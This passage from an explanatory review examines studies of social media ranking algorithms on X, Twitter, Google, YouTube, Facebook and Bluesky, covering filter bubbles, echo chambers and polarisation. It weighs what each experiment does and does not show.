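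Part of the effect may come from strangers' tweets, which only the ranked feed included. That feed also had more tweets from political opponents (16% of political tweets, compared with 11% in the other feed), and some readers may have rejected those because they disagreed with the views rather than because the tweets were angry. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the researchers recorded feelings immediately after each tweet, so the feelings may not have lasted.

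### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted. Each person had scored about twenty tweets as 1 ("yes"), 0 ("indifferent") or −1 ("no"). The simulated feed kept the ten with the highest scores and broke ties at random. Its tweets expressed less anger and partisanship than those selected by Twitter's ranking, and its readers felt happier.

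Ranking tweets by users' stated preferences would not necessarily make politics friendlier, though. Hostility fell because users said they didn't want to see their opponents' tweets, which included the attacks on their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and readers felt no better about their opponents than they did with Twitter's ranking. A platform that ranked tweets this way could reinforce echo chambers, where people mostly see views like their own.

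Amanda Agan and colleagues had found the opposite on Facebook, where ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. People may favour their own race by reflex and disown that preference when asked, whereas many stand by their preference for their own party. If so, ranking by stated preference would correct the racial bias but entrench the partisan one.

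A small change to the simulation, dropping hostile tweets first when tweets tied, avoided much of the problem. If someone says "yes" to 14 of 20 tweets and the feed has room for ten, the software can leave out four hostile tweets without showing anything the person wanted less. This feed was much less hostile towards the other side and didn't increase exposure to the reader's own side. The simulations chose from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter's algorithm had already selected for engagement, so a platform with thousands of candidates might get different results.

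Users may also want to set general priorities instead of judging posts one at a time. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let people weight the values they wanted their feed to express. The resulting feeds differed substantially from engagement-driven ones.

### Personal values and the posts X promotes

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between what people care about and what X promotes. In September and October 2024, 715 American X users completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism. A browser extension collected their feeds, and a language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed.

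The researchers used a narrower baseline than a whole chronological feed. They looked only at posts from accounts that each person followed, and examined which ones X was more likely to promote to the For You feed. X promoted posts that expressed tradition, obedience to rules and the security of society, and demoted posts that expressed caring and dependability. Strangers' posts can't explain this result because the comparison excluded them.

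The researchers then compared the order in which each person ranked the values with the order in which X amplified them. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose a woman ranks five values as caring, security, nature, tradition and pleasure, while her feed amplifies them in the order nature, security, pleasure, tradition and caring. Both lists put security second and tradition fourth, but the correlation is −0.2. A slightly negative correlation like this one indicates a poor match, though far from a complete reversal.

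Users' values had an average correlation of 0.302 with the values in posts from the accounts they followed, and the figure was the same for both parties. The correlation between users' values and the values that X amplified was −0.150. The table shows how the parties differed.

| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values X amplified, in the replication | −0.199 | 0.037 |
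| Values in posts users liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts users reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts users replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The replication confirmed the gap between the parties, but for Republicans the correlation was slightly positive. The claim that X promotes values that conflict with its users' own is therefore well supported for Democrats but not for Republicans.

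The amplification figures seem to describe the whole sample, not each person's feed. If so, X's ranking favoured values that many participants rated low, but its predictions about each individual need not have been wrong. Democrats would then get a worse match because they care less about tradition and obedience, whatever they had clicked on. A values questionnaire also doesn't measure what people want to read. Someone who puts caring first may still want to hear about a threat to national security. Milli and colleagues asked about each tweet directly, so their evidence on unwanted content is stronger.

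### The weight of a reply

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that didn't. Replies made up only 6.8% of likes, reposts and replies, yet X's 2023 formula weighted them far more heavily than likes. An angry reply could therefore lead X to show the user more such posts, which would draw more angry replies. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) makes the broader claim that people engage more with content they disagree with, but the positive correlations for likes and reposts contradict this.

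The evidence for this loop is thin. The engagement records contain 961 labelled actions by 149 people, so if 6.8% were replies, the finding is based on about 65 replies, split between the parties. X's actual weights in late 2024 are also unknown. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. In *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein told 404 Media that the party gap might arise because X has more right-wing content or because Democrats are quicker to argue with it.

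Li and Gao propose holding back a post until the software predicts enough replies and quotes, which they treat as signs of thought. In their simulation, this moved exposure away from low-credibility sources without reducing engagement. But if replies are often quarrels, that also weakens this remedy, because a post that provokes an argument would easily pass the test.

The strongest support for the loop came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who responded to the study by saying that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke anger to get a reaction. According to 404 Media, Bier wrote, "We were aware that angry replies were causing people to see more" of it. In July 2026, X gave predicted replies a "15x boost" when the post came from a friend, and Bier said this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

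Bier's statement is rare evidence of what a company knew, but it came without data. It doesn't show whether anyone designed the feed to provoke people or how long X knew about the problem before acting. The size of the boost is also unclear, because the increase for mutual followers that one blogger found in X's August code adds 15 to a reply's weight but only quadruples it. Researchers could check the claimed improvement by collecting feeds again with the same extension and questionnaire. If angry replies caused the mismatch, the values X amplifies should now be closer to those of its Democratic users.

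## Evidence on filter bubbles

The activist Eli Pariser popularized the term "filter bubble" in a 2011 book of that name. He argued that search engines and social networks had begun to guess what each person wanted and were therefore showing everyone a different selection of information. Pariser wrote that each person is alone in a filter bubble, cannot see the filter and never chose to enter. By contrast, someone who buys a conservative newspaper shares it with its other readers and knows roughly what it leaves out.

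The filter bubble argument rests on three claims that need different evidence: that personalisation narrows what people see, that it does so more than their own choices would, and that the narrowing changes their views. An echo chamber can form even if none of these is true, since people can surround themselves with allies without an algorithm. X tends to show Democrats posts they object to, which does not fit the theory well.

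### What Google shows and what people click

In 2023 Ronald Robertson, who had worked on the early experiments with biased search rankings, and his colleagues published a study of what Google showed people around the US elections of 2018 and 2020. Volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the links on their results pages, the ones they followed and the other pages they visited, according to Scimex's *Are Google Search algorithms creating an online 'echo chamber'*. The data covered 102,114 search results for 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 for 418 people in 2020, according to Northeastern University.

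People's politics had only a "small and inconsistent relationship" with how many partisan and unreliable sources Google showed them, but predicted what they clicked more consistently. Unreliable news was rarer in the search results than among the links people followed, and Nature Asia reports that the gap was widest for strongly right-wing users. According to Tech Policy Press, the researchers concluded that Google contributed little to the reading of unreliable news compared with other routes, such as going straight to a favourite site. Quartz noted that they did not fully clear the company, because Google did show some participants highly partisan and unreliable news.

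This is strong evidence that people's choices narrow their news more than Google does. The test even made a filter bubble easier to find, because results could have differed by party either through personalisation or because partisans search for different things. But the researchers scored the partisanship of whole sources, so they would miss differences between pages from the same source. For example, two people can get the same respectable health websites, but one reads only about the dangers of coffee and the other only about its benefits.

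Leung and Urminsky found that search tools answer a slanted question as worded, and they also measured how often people ask slanted questions. They asked 768 people what they would type into Google to learn about six topics, including nuclear energy and crime. Between 9% and 34% of the queries were slanted, depending on the topic, and the slant tended to match what the person already believed (correlations of 0.13 to 0.24). When people picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34. Only 8% of them said they had worded the query to confirm their belief, so most of the slant seems to have been unintentional.

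The wording of a search affected what people believed afterward. People told to search for "nuclear energy is good" ended up 1.39 standard deviations more favourable to it than people told to search for "nuclear energy is bad". The difference for forecasts of crime was only 0.29 standard deviations. In a laboratory experiment with 346 Dutch undergraduates, 52% of those assigned to search for caffeine's benefits took home a caffeinated energy drink instead of a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those assigned to search for its risks.

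Effects of that size come from assigning people opposite queries, and most people's own queries are milder. In another experiment, 751 people rated their beliefs about caffeine before and after searching. Two people who started one point apart typically ended 0.64 points apart after using their own queries and 0.55 points apart after using a balanced query that the researchers supplied. Narrow searching partly explains why beliefs survive a search, but most of the gap remained even with the balanced query.

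People with different beliefs can see different evidence even if Google sends identical results to everyone who types the same words, because they type different words. Turning off personalisation, the obvious remedy for a filter bubble, would therefore not prevent this. In the experiments, broader results loosened people's beliefs, and people rated them as just as useful and relevant as ordinary results. It is unknown whether those beliefs also became more accurate, because the experiments had no right answers to compare them with. When the evidence strongly favours one side, showing both sides equally could make people worse informed.

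### Automated accounts on YouTube

YouTube has more room to personalise than a search engine, because it recommends videos to people who haven't typed anything. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 automated accounts. Each watched 30 seconds of 100 political videos from one of five positions, from very left to very right. The researchers placed a video on that scale by looking at who had shared it on Twitter. If those people followed *R* prominent right-wing accounts and *L* prominent left-wing ones, the video's slant was

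(R − L) / (R + L)

so a video whose sharers followed 80 right-wing accounts and 20 left-wing ones would score 0.6, the threshold for "very right".

The accounts' homepages matched their training, though some opposing videos got through.

| Training | Own side, top recommendation | Own side, first eight | Opposing side, top recommendation | Opposing side, first eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very left | 77% | 57% | 16% | 23% |
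| Very right | 82% | 69% | 8% | 14% |

Haroon and colleagues had accounts follow YouTube's "up next" recommendation for 20 videos. The average slant of the like-minded videos watched moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left accounts. The researchers call these shifts too small to matter much, though critics often say that YouTube leads people down a "rabbit hole" of ever more extreme videos. Very-right accounts did get 37% more very-right recommendations by the end of the trail than at the start.

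The share of recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had listed as problematic rose from 1.2% to 2.5% by the tenth video, and 36% of accounts received at least one such recommendation. These figures are compatible, since a 2% chance at each of 20 steps gives about a one-in-three chance overall. However, the lists are broad and include categories called "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative" alongside QAnon.

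Accounts trained on centrist videos got more right-leaning top recommendations (44%) than centrist ones (30%). In a 2022 study by Megan Brown and colleagues, real users followed recommendations from their own accounts, and these also leaned centre-right whatever the user's politics. This shared lean isn't a filter bubble, though it may matter a great deal for politics.

The homepage results are good evidence that personalisation narrows what YouTube offers, but they can't show that it does so more than a viewer's own choices would. For example, a committed right-wing viewer might get recommendations that are 82% right-leaning, but choose 95% right-leaning videos on his own. Following the recommendations would then broaden what he watches.

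### Separating the recommender from the viewer

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, built bots from the viewing histories of real people. For each test, they took a sequence of 120 videos watched by one member of a panel whose desktop browsing the ratings company Nielsen records. Four bots each watched the first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the person's actual next 60 videos. Another always took the top "up next" recommendation, the third picked at random from the recommendations beside the video, and the fourth picked at random from the homepage.

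The researchers scored each video from the politics of its channel, with higher scores further right, and subtracted:

viewer's preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the bot watched

If a right-wing viewer's later videos average 0.20 and the "up next" bot's average 0.12, the difference is 0.08, and relying on YouTube's recommendations would have given the viewer less partisan videos. If the bot's videos average 0.25, the difference is −0.05, and the recommendations would have given the viewer videos further to the right.

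Heavy viewers of far-right videos made up only 1.12% of the histories, so the researchers oversampled them. Of the 125 histories they used, 93 came from this group and 32 from centrists. For centrists, the four bots were shown similar videos. For far-right viewers, all three rule-following bots drifted towards less partisan videos than the person had watched, and the gap was larger for people who had watched more far-right material. An extra experiment with far-left viewers had similar results.

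When viewers start watching different videos, their recommendations can change too. In one experiment, bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the recommendations beside the video after the bots had watched 30 to 40 centrist ones. A few remained on the homepage after 90, and their number fell more slowly for bots that had started with 120 videos.

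Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing on YouTube mostly reflects what people want. That is the best-supported reading for the videos people would watch next, but "preference" in the formula includes choices that real viewers made with YouTube's recommendations on the screen. Nobody observed what they would have watched without any. If earlier recommendations had given someone a taste for far-right videos, the subtraction would include that taste in the viewer's own preference. The models of systems that change their users' preferences describe this possibility. A bot's average partisanship also falls if it moves on to non-political videos such as football highlights, so "less partisan" may mean less politics instead of more balanced politics.

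The bots also tested YouTube's early 2023 algorithm. YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019 and said this cut viewing of "borderline" content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. Researchers can no longer run the same test on the earlier algorithm.

Short video gives viewers less choice, because the next clip starts when they swipe. A 2025 study led by Mert Can Cakmak classified 685,842 videos to track what YouTube Shorts recommended after political clips. Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content* (2025) reports that the recommendations drifted towards ordinary entertainment. This is the opposite of a rabbit hole, although the algorithm still reduces how much political content people see. It also contrasts with the test in which Instagram recommended antisemitic videos to an account that had watched only self-improvement clips. There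 are too few studies to extend the YouTube findings to short video in general.

### Cutting like-minded content on Facebook

A feed full of agreeable posts does no political harm if it doesn't change people's opinions. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested whether it does, with Meta's cooperation, during the 2020 US election. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

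"Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing" measured the feeds of all active adult users in the United States. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups on their own political side and 14.7% from the other side. Political posts made up only about 7% of what the median user saw. A friend's posts counted as like-minded if Facebook's software predicted that the friend shared the user's politics, even if the posts were holiday photographs. Since people choose their friends, these figures describe echo chambers more than the effects of personalisation.

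In the experiment, Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of about half of 23,377 consenting users for three months. The share of posts they saw from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2%. The share from sources on the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and posts from sources that leaned neither way made up the rest of the difference. These users saw slightly less uncivil content and fewer posts from sources that repeatedly shared misinformation. They also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

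The researchers found no statistically significant effect on participants' opinions across eight outcomes, including affective polarisation, ideological extremity and belief in false claims that suited the person's own party. They could rule out changes larger than 0.12 of a standard deviation, and seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 of zero.

The result is precise, but the change in political content was small in absolute terms. People in the control group saw 267 posts a day. If the share of political posts was typical, about 18 of those were political, and about ten of the 18 came from their own side. Cutting those ten by a third removes three or four posts a day from people who were also hearing about a presidential campaign on television, at work and at home.

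Nyhan and colleagues point out that adding like-minded content might increase polarisation more than removing it reduces polarisation, and that the experiment could not undo the effects of years of earlier use. The result is strong evidence against the idea that Facebook could quickly reduce polarisation by showing people fewer like-minded posts, but weaker evidence against the idea that such posts helped to form people's opinions in the first place.

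### Slanted recommendations on an imitation YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of making recommendations more one-sided. They built a website that resembled YouTube and stocked it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After a starting video, participants chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. For half of the participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just seen, while the rest got two from each side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

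Slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had almost no effect on their political views. The few significant shifts were of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), all in one of the three experiments with this design. A shift of 0.04 is equivalent to 16% of people moving one step on every five-point question.

Its authors call this experiment the most credible test to date, and it is more realistic than forcing people to watch a single clip. But the slanted recommendations changed people's viewing only slightly. They raised the liberal share of the videos chosen by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 among conservatives. Over four choices, that is about a quarter of a video per liberal and half a video per conservative. The experiment could therefore easily miss the effect of thoroughly one-sided viewing.

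Liu and colleagues also randomly assigned moderates a conservative or liberal starting video, followed by slanted recommendations, and the moderates' opinions moved slightly towards the video's side. A fourth experiment fixed the whole sequence, as autoplay does, and made the videos either equally extreme or steadily more extreme. Moderates again moved slightly towards the side they were shown, but rising extremity made no detectable difference to anyone. So one-sided videos can persuade people who have no firm view, at least in the short term. The researchers did not find an extra effect from slanting the recommendations.

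Haroon's group ran a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges towards balanced news changed what the users watched but again had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

### Why the reviews disagree

*Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* (2022) concluded that YouTube's recommender "can facilitate pathways to problematic content". In the same year, a literature review for the Reuters Institute, led by Amy Ross Arguedas, found no support for the filter bubble hypothesis and judged echo chambers much rarer than people assume. Both conclusions can be right, because a pathway exists if a bot that clicks on every recommendation reaches an extremist channel, even if few people ever follow it. Much of the YouTube research also used the pre-2019 algorithm or accounts with no viewing history.

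In 2025 David Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 129 studies to find out why researchers disagreed about echo chambers. Studies that map who connects with whom, usually from social media data, tend to find echo chambers, while studies of what people see and surveys covering all the media people use tend not to.

Studies can disagree about filter bubbles just because they use different denominators. The median Facebook user got 55% of their political content from like-minded sources, which sounds like an echo chamber, but like-minded political content made up roughly 4% of everything in the feed. The share is smaller still when television and conversation are included. These smaller figures are a better guide to what could be shaping a typical person's opinions, while the 55% figure is more relevant to someone who gets most of their politics from Facebook.

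### The heavily exposed minority

Defenders of Pariser's claim can reply that these averages conceal a small group whom the algorithm does harm, and the statistics allow for this. Suppose 1% of the people in the Facebook experiment changed by a full standard deviation, a dramatic shift, and nobody else changed. The average would move by 0.01 of a standard deviation, which is less than 0.019, the smallest effect on affective polarisation that the experiment could reliably detect.

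Nyhan and colleagues ran 272 subgroup tests to look for vulnerable groups, including tests by how much like-minded content people had seen beforehand, and found no significant effects. One in five Facebook users (20.6%), or nearly 48 million people, got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources. The tests make it unlikely that the experiment had a large effect on a group that big, but they do not rule out a large effect on a group as small as 1% of users.

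Annie Chen and colleagues combined surveys with browser records from 2020 to study who watches extremist channels on YouTube, and published the results in 2023. In early figures from their panel, quoted in the 2022 review, 9.2% of people had watched at least one video from such a channel. A much smaller group did most of the viewing, and its members tended to score high on racial resentment or hostile sexism. They usually subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. YouTube rarely recommended the channels' videos to people who did not subscribe, but it recommended more of them to people who were already watching them.

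This evidence supports part of the reply. Heavy viewers do get a narrow and sometimes ugly selection, which an average over all users would hide. But the bots built from far-right viewers' histories tested what the algorithm recommends to such people, and the recommendations were milder than what the viewers went on to watch. The algorithm appears to serve a preference these viewers already have.

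It is harder to establish how viewers became interested in extremist channels. Someone who subscribed to one in 2020 may first have found it through a recommendation in 2017, but the browser records would show only their later viewing as a subscriber. Experiments with bots also can't test whether a steady supply of these videos hardens people's views. That would require recruiting several thousand of these viewers, removing the recommendations for a random half, and measuring everyone's beliefs for a year or more. Recruitment could be difficult, since Liu and colleagues had trouble finding enough people willing to watch videos for 23 minutes.

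## Field experiments comparing algorithmic and chronological feeds

Researchers can test how a ranking system affects people by giving a different feed to a random half of a sample of a platform's existing users. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should start out alike in politics, habits and temperament. If they later differ by more than chance would explain, the feed is the likely cause.

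Some participants will switch back to their old feed. Dropping them from the analysis could bias the comparison, because people who keep an unfamiliar feed for weeks may differ from those who give up after a day. Researchers therefore usually compare everyone assigned to one feed with everyone assigned to the other, regardless of which feed they ended up using. They call the difference in outcomes an intention-to-treat effect.

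This is smaller than the effect of actually using the feed. Suppose an algorithmic feed raises anyone's score on an opinion scale by 10 points. If 85% of the people assigned to it use it, that group's average rises by 8.5 points. If 15% of the chronological group use it too, their average rises by 1.5 points. The effect of assignment is then 7 points, and dividing by the difference in use recovers the full effect:

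7 / (0.85 − 0.15) = 10

The 7-point figure is a better guide to what would happen if a platform changed its default feed and let people change back. The 10-point figure applies to people who use whichever feed the researchers assign them. The division is valid only if assignment affects people solely through the feed they use.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US election campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues ran two experiments with Meta's cooperation, at the same time as the experiment that reduced like-minded content. In the first, they gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. In the second, they removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random group of Facebook users. They published the results in 2023.

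| Outcome | Chronological feed | No reshared posts |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the platform | Less time and activity | Fewer clicks and reactions |
| Political content | More on both platforms | Less political news |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | More on both platforms | Less |
| Uncivil content | Less on Facebook | – |
| Knowledge | No detectable change | Less knowledge of the news |
| Polarisation and political attitudes | No detectable change | No detectable change |

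The first experiment only partly supports critics of algorithmic ranking. Facebook's algorithm showed people more uncivil posts than a chronological feed did, but less political content and less content from untrustworthy sources.

The second is a rough real-world test of Germano and colleagues' model, in which rewarding shares spreads misinformation. As the model would predict, people whose feeds had no reshares saw less from untrustworthy sources and clicked on less partisan news. But they also learned less about current events, so reshared posts must have informed people as well as exposing them to bad sources. It is uncertain how far that loss of knowledge would extend to Facebook users in general.

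In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected that Facebook had not been running its usual algorithm during the experiment. Around the election, the company made emergency changes to its ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. They found that misinformation's share of views fell by about a quarter while these changes were in force. The comparison group therefore saw less misinformation than the ranked feed usually contains, and readers of the study could wrongly conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

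Guess and colleagues stood by their results and pointed out that their paper had said the findings might differ under a different algorithm. Random assignment makes the comparison between the two feeds fair, but it doesn't ensure that either feed is typical. The objection most weakens the finding about untrustworthy sources, but it also weakens the null results on attitudes, because a more harmful ranked feed might have had effects that this one did not. As Gauthier and colleagues note, any platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling the researchers.

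### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In July 2023, Gauthier and colleagues recruited American X users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. X let users choose between the two, so the researchers didn't need its help. In all, 4,965 people completed surveys before and after the experiment.

Before the experiment, 76% of participants had used the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and 24% had used the chronological one. Random assignment moved some people in each group to the other feed. The table shows, in percentage points, how those who switched in each direction differed from similar people who kept their old feed.

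| Outcome | Switched the algorithm on | Switched it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Put Republican priorities such as immigration and crime first | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every effect in the first column is statistically significant, and none in the second is. When the researchers combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index, switching the algorithm on moved people's views 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The plausible range is 0.04 to 0.21, so the shift could be tiny or moderately important. The combined index addresses the concern that a few questions showed an effect by chance.

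These are the effects of being assigned to a feed, whether or not participants kept to it. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the figure was 89% among those whose browsers the researchers could check. The estimated effects on people who complied were similar.

Switching the algorithm on made people more sceptical of the case against Trump, but it did not change their partisanship or their affective polarisation (dislike of political opponents), for which the combined estimate was almost exactly zero. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties are too rigid to change in seven weeks. The shift in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved, but the sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

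A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33.0% and 32.0% respectively. The feeds differed more in their sources. Posts from news organisations made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feed and 26.7% of the chronological one, while posts from political activists made up 27.3% and 21.5%.

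People who switched the algorithm off got much more news from both liberal and conservative outlets, but their opinions did not move back. This makes it less likely that the loss of news, rather than the small increase in conservative posts, caused the shift in opinion.

### Lasting follows as an explanation

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm introduces people to conservative activists, whom they then choose to follow. The activists' posts still appear in the chronological feed, so switching off the algorithm does not undo its influence. This would also explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on attitudes, since nearly all Facebook users had already spent years with a ranked feed.

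One test supports the explanation. The researchers looked at what participants would see in a chronological feed after the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for people who had stayed with the chronological setting. There was no such difference before the experiment.

The survey answers are also consistent with the algorithm shifting people's views by a certain amount and then having little further effect. Of the people who stayed with the chronological feed, 33% did not view Ukraine's president positively, compared with 41% of those who had just switched to the algorithm and 41% of those who had used it all along. On Republican priorities and the Trump investigations, the new users' answers were also close to those of long-standing users.

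However, the researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the participants who began with the chronological feed. A difference of 3.7 percentage points between two halves of that group amounts to about ten people.

All the results on switching the algorithm on come from 1,206 people who had opted out of X's default algorithmic feed. They were slightly older than the other participants, more likely to be white and more likely to have a college degree, and they used X more for news. Adjusting for these differences left the results much the same, but it could not account for differences the survey did not measure, such as a desire for control, an example Gauthier and colleagues give. People with that desire might react unusually strongly to an algorithmic feed. If so, switching the algorithm on would affect most users less, and it would be less puzzling that switching it off had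 no effect.

The experiment also did not directly measure whether the algorithm's influence lasts, because the people who had switched it on still had it on when the researchers surveyed them. Researchers could test this directly by switching the algorithm on for a random group of chronological users, switching it off after seven weeks, and asking for their opinions some months later. If following activists makes the influence last, removing the newly followed accounts for a random half of that group should weaken it.

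### Three purpose-built feeds on Bluesky

X's algorithm differs from a chronological feed in so many ways that an experiment comparing the two can't show which differences matter. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, avoided part of this problem by building their own feeds on Bluesky, which lets outsiders write ranking software for its users. *Nature* accepted the study plan before the researchers had any results, which limited their freedom to pick convenient analyses.

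Researchers randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election. The chronological feed drew on Bluesky's general stream of posts, not just on accounts the user followed, so its content closely matched what people on the platform were posting. The engagement-based feed took the posts with the most reactions across Bluesky and picked those most like the ones the user had engaged with before.

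The researchers called the third feed "diversified extremity". It also favoured posts that the user was likely to engage with, but it marked down political posts that were probably toxic or that came from people who had posted more than five times that day. It marked up constructive political posts. In a pilot version, which left out the penalty for frequent posters, the score was

score = ln(likes) × (0.965*t* + 1.02*c*) / (*t* + *c*)

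where *t* is the estimated probability that a reader would call the post toxic and *c* the probability that they would call it constructive. Take a rude post with 1,000 likes, a *t* of 0.8 and a *c* of 0.1. A constructive post with those two probabilities reversed would need about 750 likes to match it. The adjustment is mild, since a popular insult still easily outranks a thoughtful post that few people liked.

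The engagement-based feed showed people much more outrage and politics than the chronological one. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that both increased by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a 57.3% increase in political posts after the election, so the 80% figure probably refers to outrage.

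Posts from accounts the user didn't follow were an important source of the toxicity. At the peak, 15.8% of them were toxic, compared with 10.0% of posts from accounts the user followed. A platform could therefore reduce users' exposure to toxic posts by showing them fewer posts from accounts they don't follow, even if it kept ranking by engagement.

The third feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement-based one. Kellogg Insight describes this as a by-product of limiting frequent posters, but the software also penalised toxic posts directly, so some of the reduction came from that penalty. One of *Nature*'s referees said of the plan that measuring the reduction was "almost like a manipulation check". The experiment can't show how much of the reduction came from limiting frequent posters, because no group's feed did only that.

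The redesigned feed contained slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement-based feed, although it was meant to promote them. Brady's group traced this to two causes. First, about 10% of the posts that their software labelled constructive also expressed moral outrage, so the engagement-based feed, which amplified outrage, amplified these too. Second, the redesign held back frequent posters, who wrote many of the constructive posts.

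### Perceptions and behaviour on Bluesky

Compared with people who had the chronological feed, people with the engagement-based feed thought that members of the two parties disliked each other more, particularly after the election. They also thought that toxic political posts were less common and less acceptable, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

Before the election, people with the engagement-based feed estimated the share of toxic political posts on Bluesky at 3.75 percentage points lower than people with the chronological feed did, even though their feed showed them more such posts. The gap was not statistically significant after the election. Bluesky users' estimates barely depended on their feed, whereas participants in the same researchers' simulated norm-learning studies had treated an angry feed as a fair sample of what others post. In an analysis adjusting for how often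 people logged in, chronological users overestimated the share of toxic posts by about 33 points and engagement users by about 29. On these figures, the engagement-based feed made estimates slightly more accurate, although Brady and colleagues describe it as making them less accurate before the election.

The participants also rated how acceptable other people on Bluesky found toxic political posts, on a scale from −50 to 50. The researchers compared these ratings with how acceptable participants themselves found such posts. People with the engagement-based feed gave ratings about 5 points lower than people with the chronological feed, and thought others less tolerant of toxicity than they were. A quotation in Northwestern University's release mistakenly reverses this finding. In Kellogg Insight, Brady suggests that toxic posts often come with angry replies, which lead readers to conclude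 that the community disapproves, but the experiment didn't test this.

The error was also small. In the analysis that adjusts for log-ins, users of the chronological feed overestimated others' tolerance by about 2 points, while users of the engagement feed underestimated it by about 3 points. Because the errors are similar in size, it is hard to call either feed the accurate one.

The engagement-based feed did not make people significantly more likely to like, share or write toxic or political posts. But hardly anyone in the study engaged with such posts, so the researchers could detect only large changes. For most kinds of content, they could rule out falls of more than about 50–70% and rises of more than about 100–175%. They could have missed a 50% rise in the likelihood of engaging with political posts.

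The number of log-ins did not differ between the feeds either, which Brady's group takes as a sign that a platform can reduce toxic content without losing activity. That conclusion is weak because the instructions required everyone to log in twice a day. A person who found the chronological feed dull would have logged in just as often, but perhaps for less time. In the Facebook and Instagram experiment, which had no such requirement, people with a chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms.

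The surveys are better evidence for the redesign. After the election, people with the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did. This stated preference suggests that at least some of what engagement-based ranking added was unwelcome.

Of the 2,000 people who enrolled, 1,834 opened their assigned feed and 1,475 took part in enough weeks to be included in the main analysis. Excluding the rest departs from the rule of comparing everyone in the group they were assigned to. Dropout was somewhat higher with the chronological feed (21.8%) than with the redesigned one (17.2%), but the difference could be due to chance. The main conclusions held when the researchers relaxed the inclusion rules and analyzed more people.

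### Reconciling the results

Ranking changed what people saw in all of the experiments, but the changes differed by platform. The chronological feed contained more political content than the ranked one on Facebook and Instagram, but less on X and Bluesky. The results differed because each company or research team had chosen different things to promote, so researchers can't treat "the algorithm" as a single treatment and average its effect across platforms.

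Switching between ranked and chronological feeds did not detectably change affective polarisation on Facebook, Instagram or X, but a switch changes many kinds of content at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down, which did change affective polarisation.

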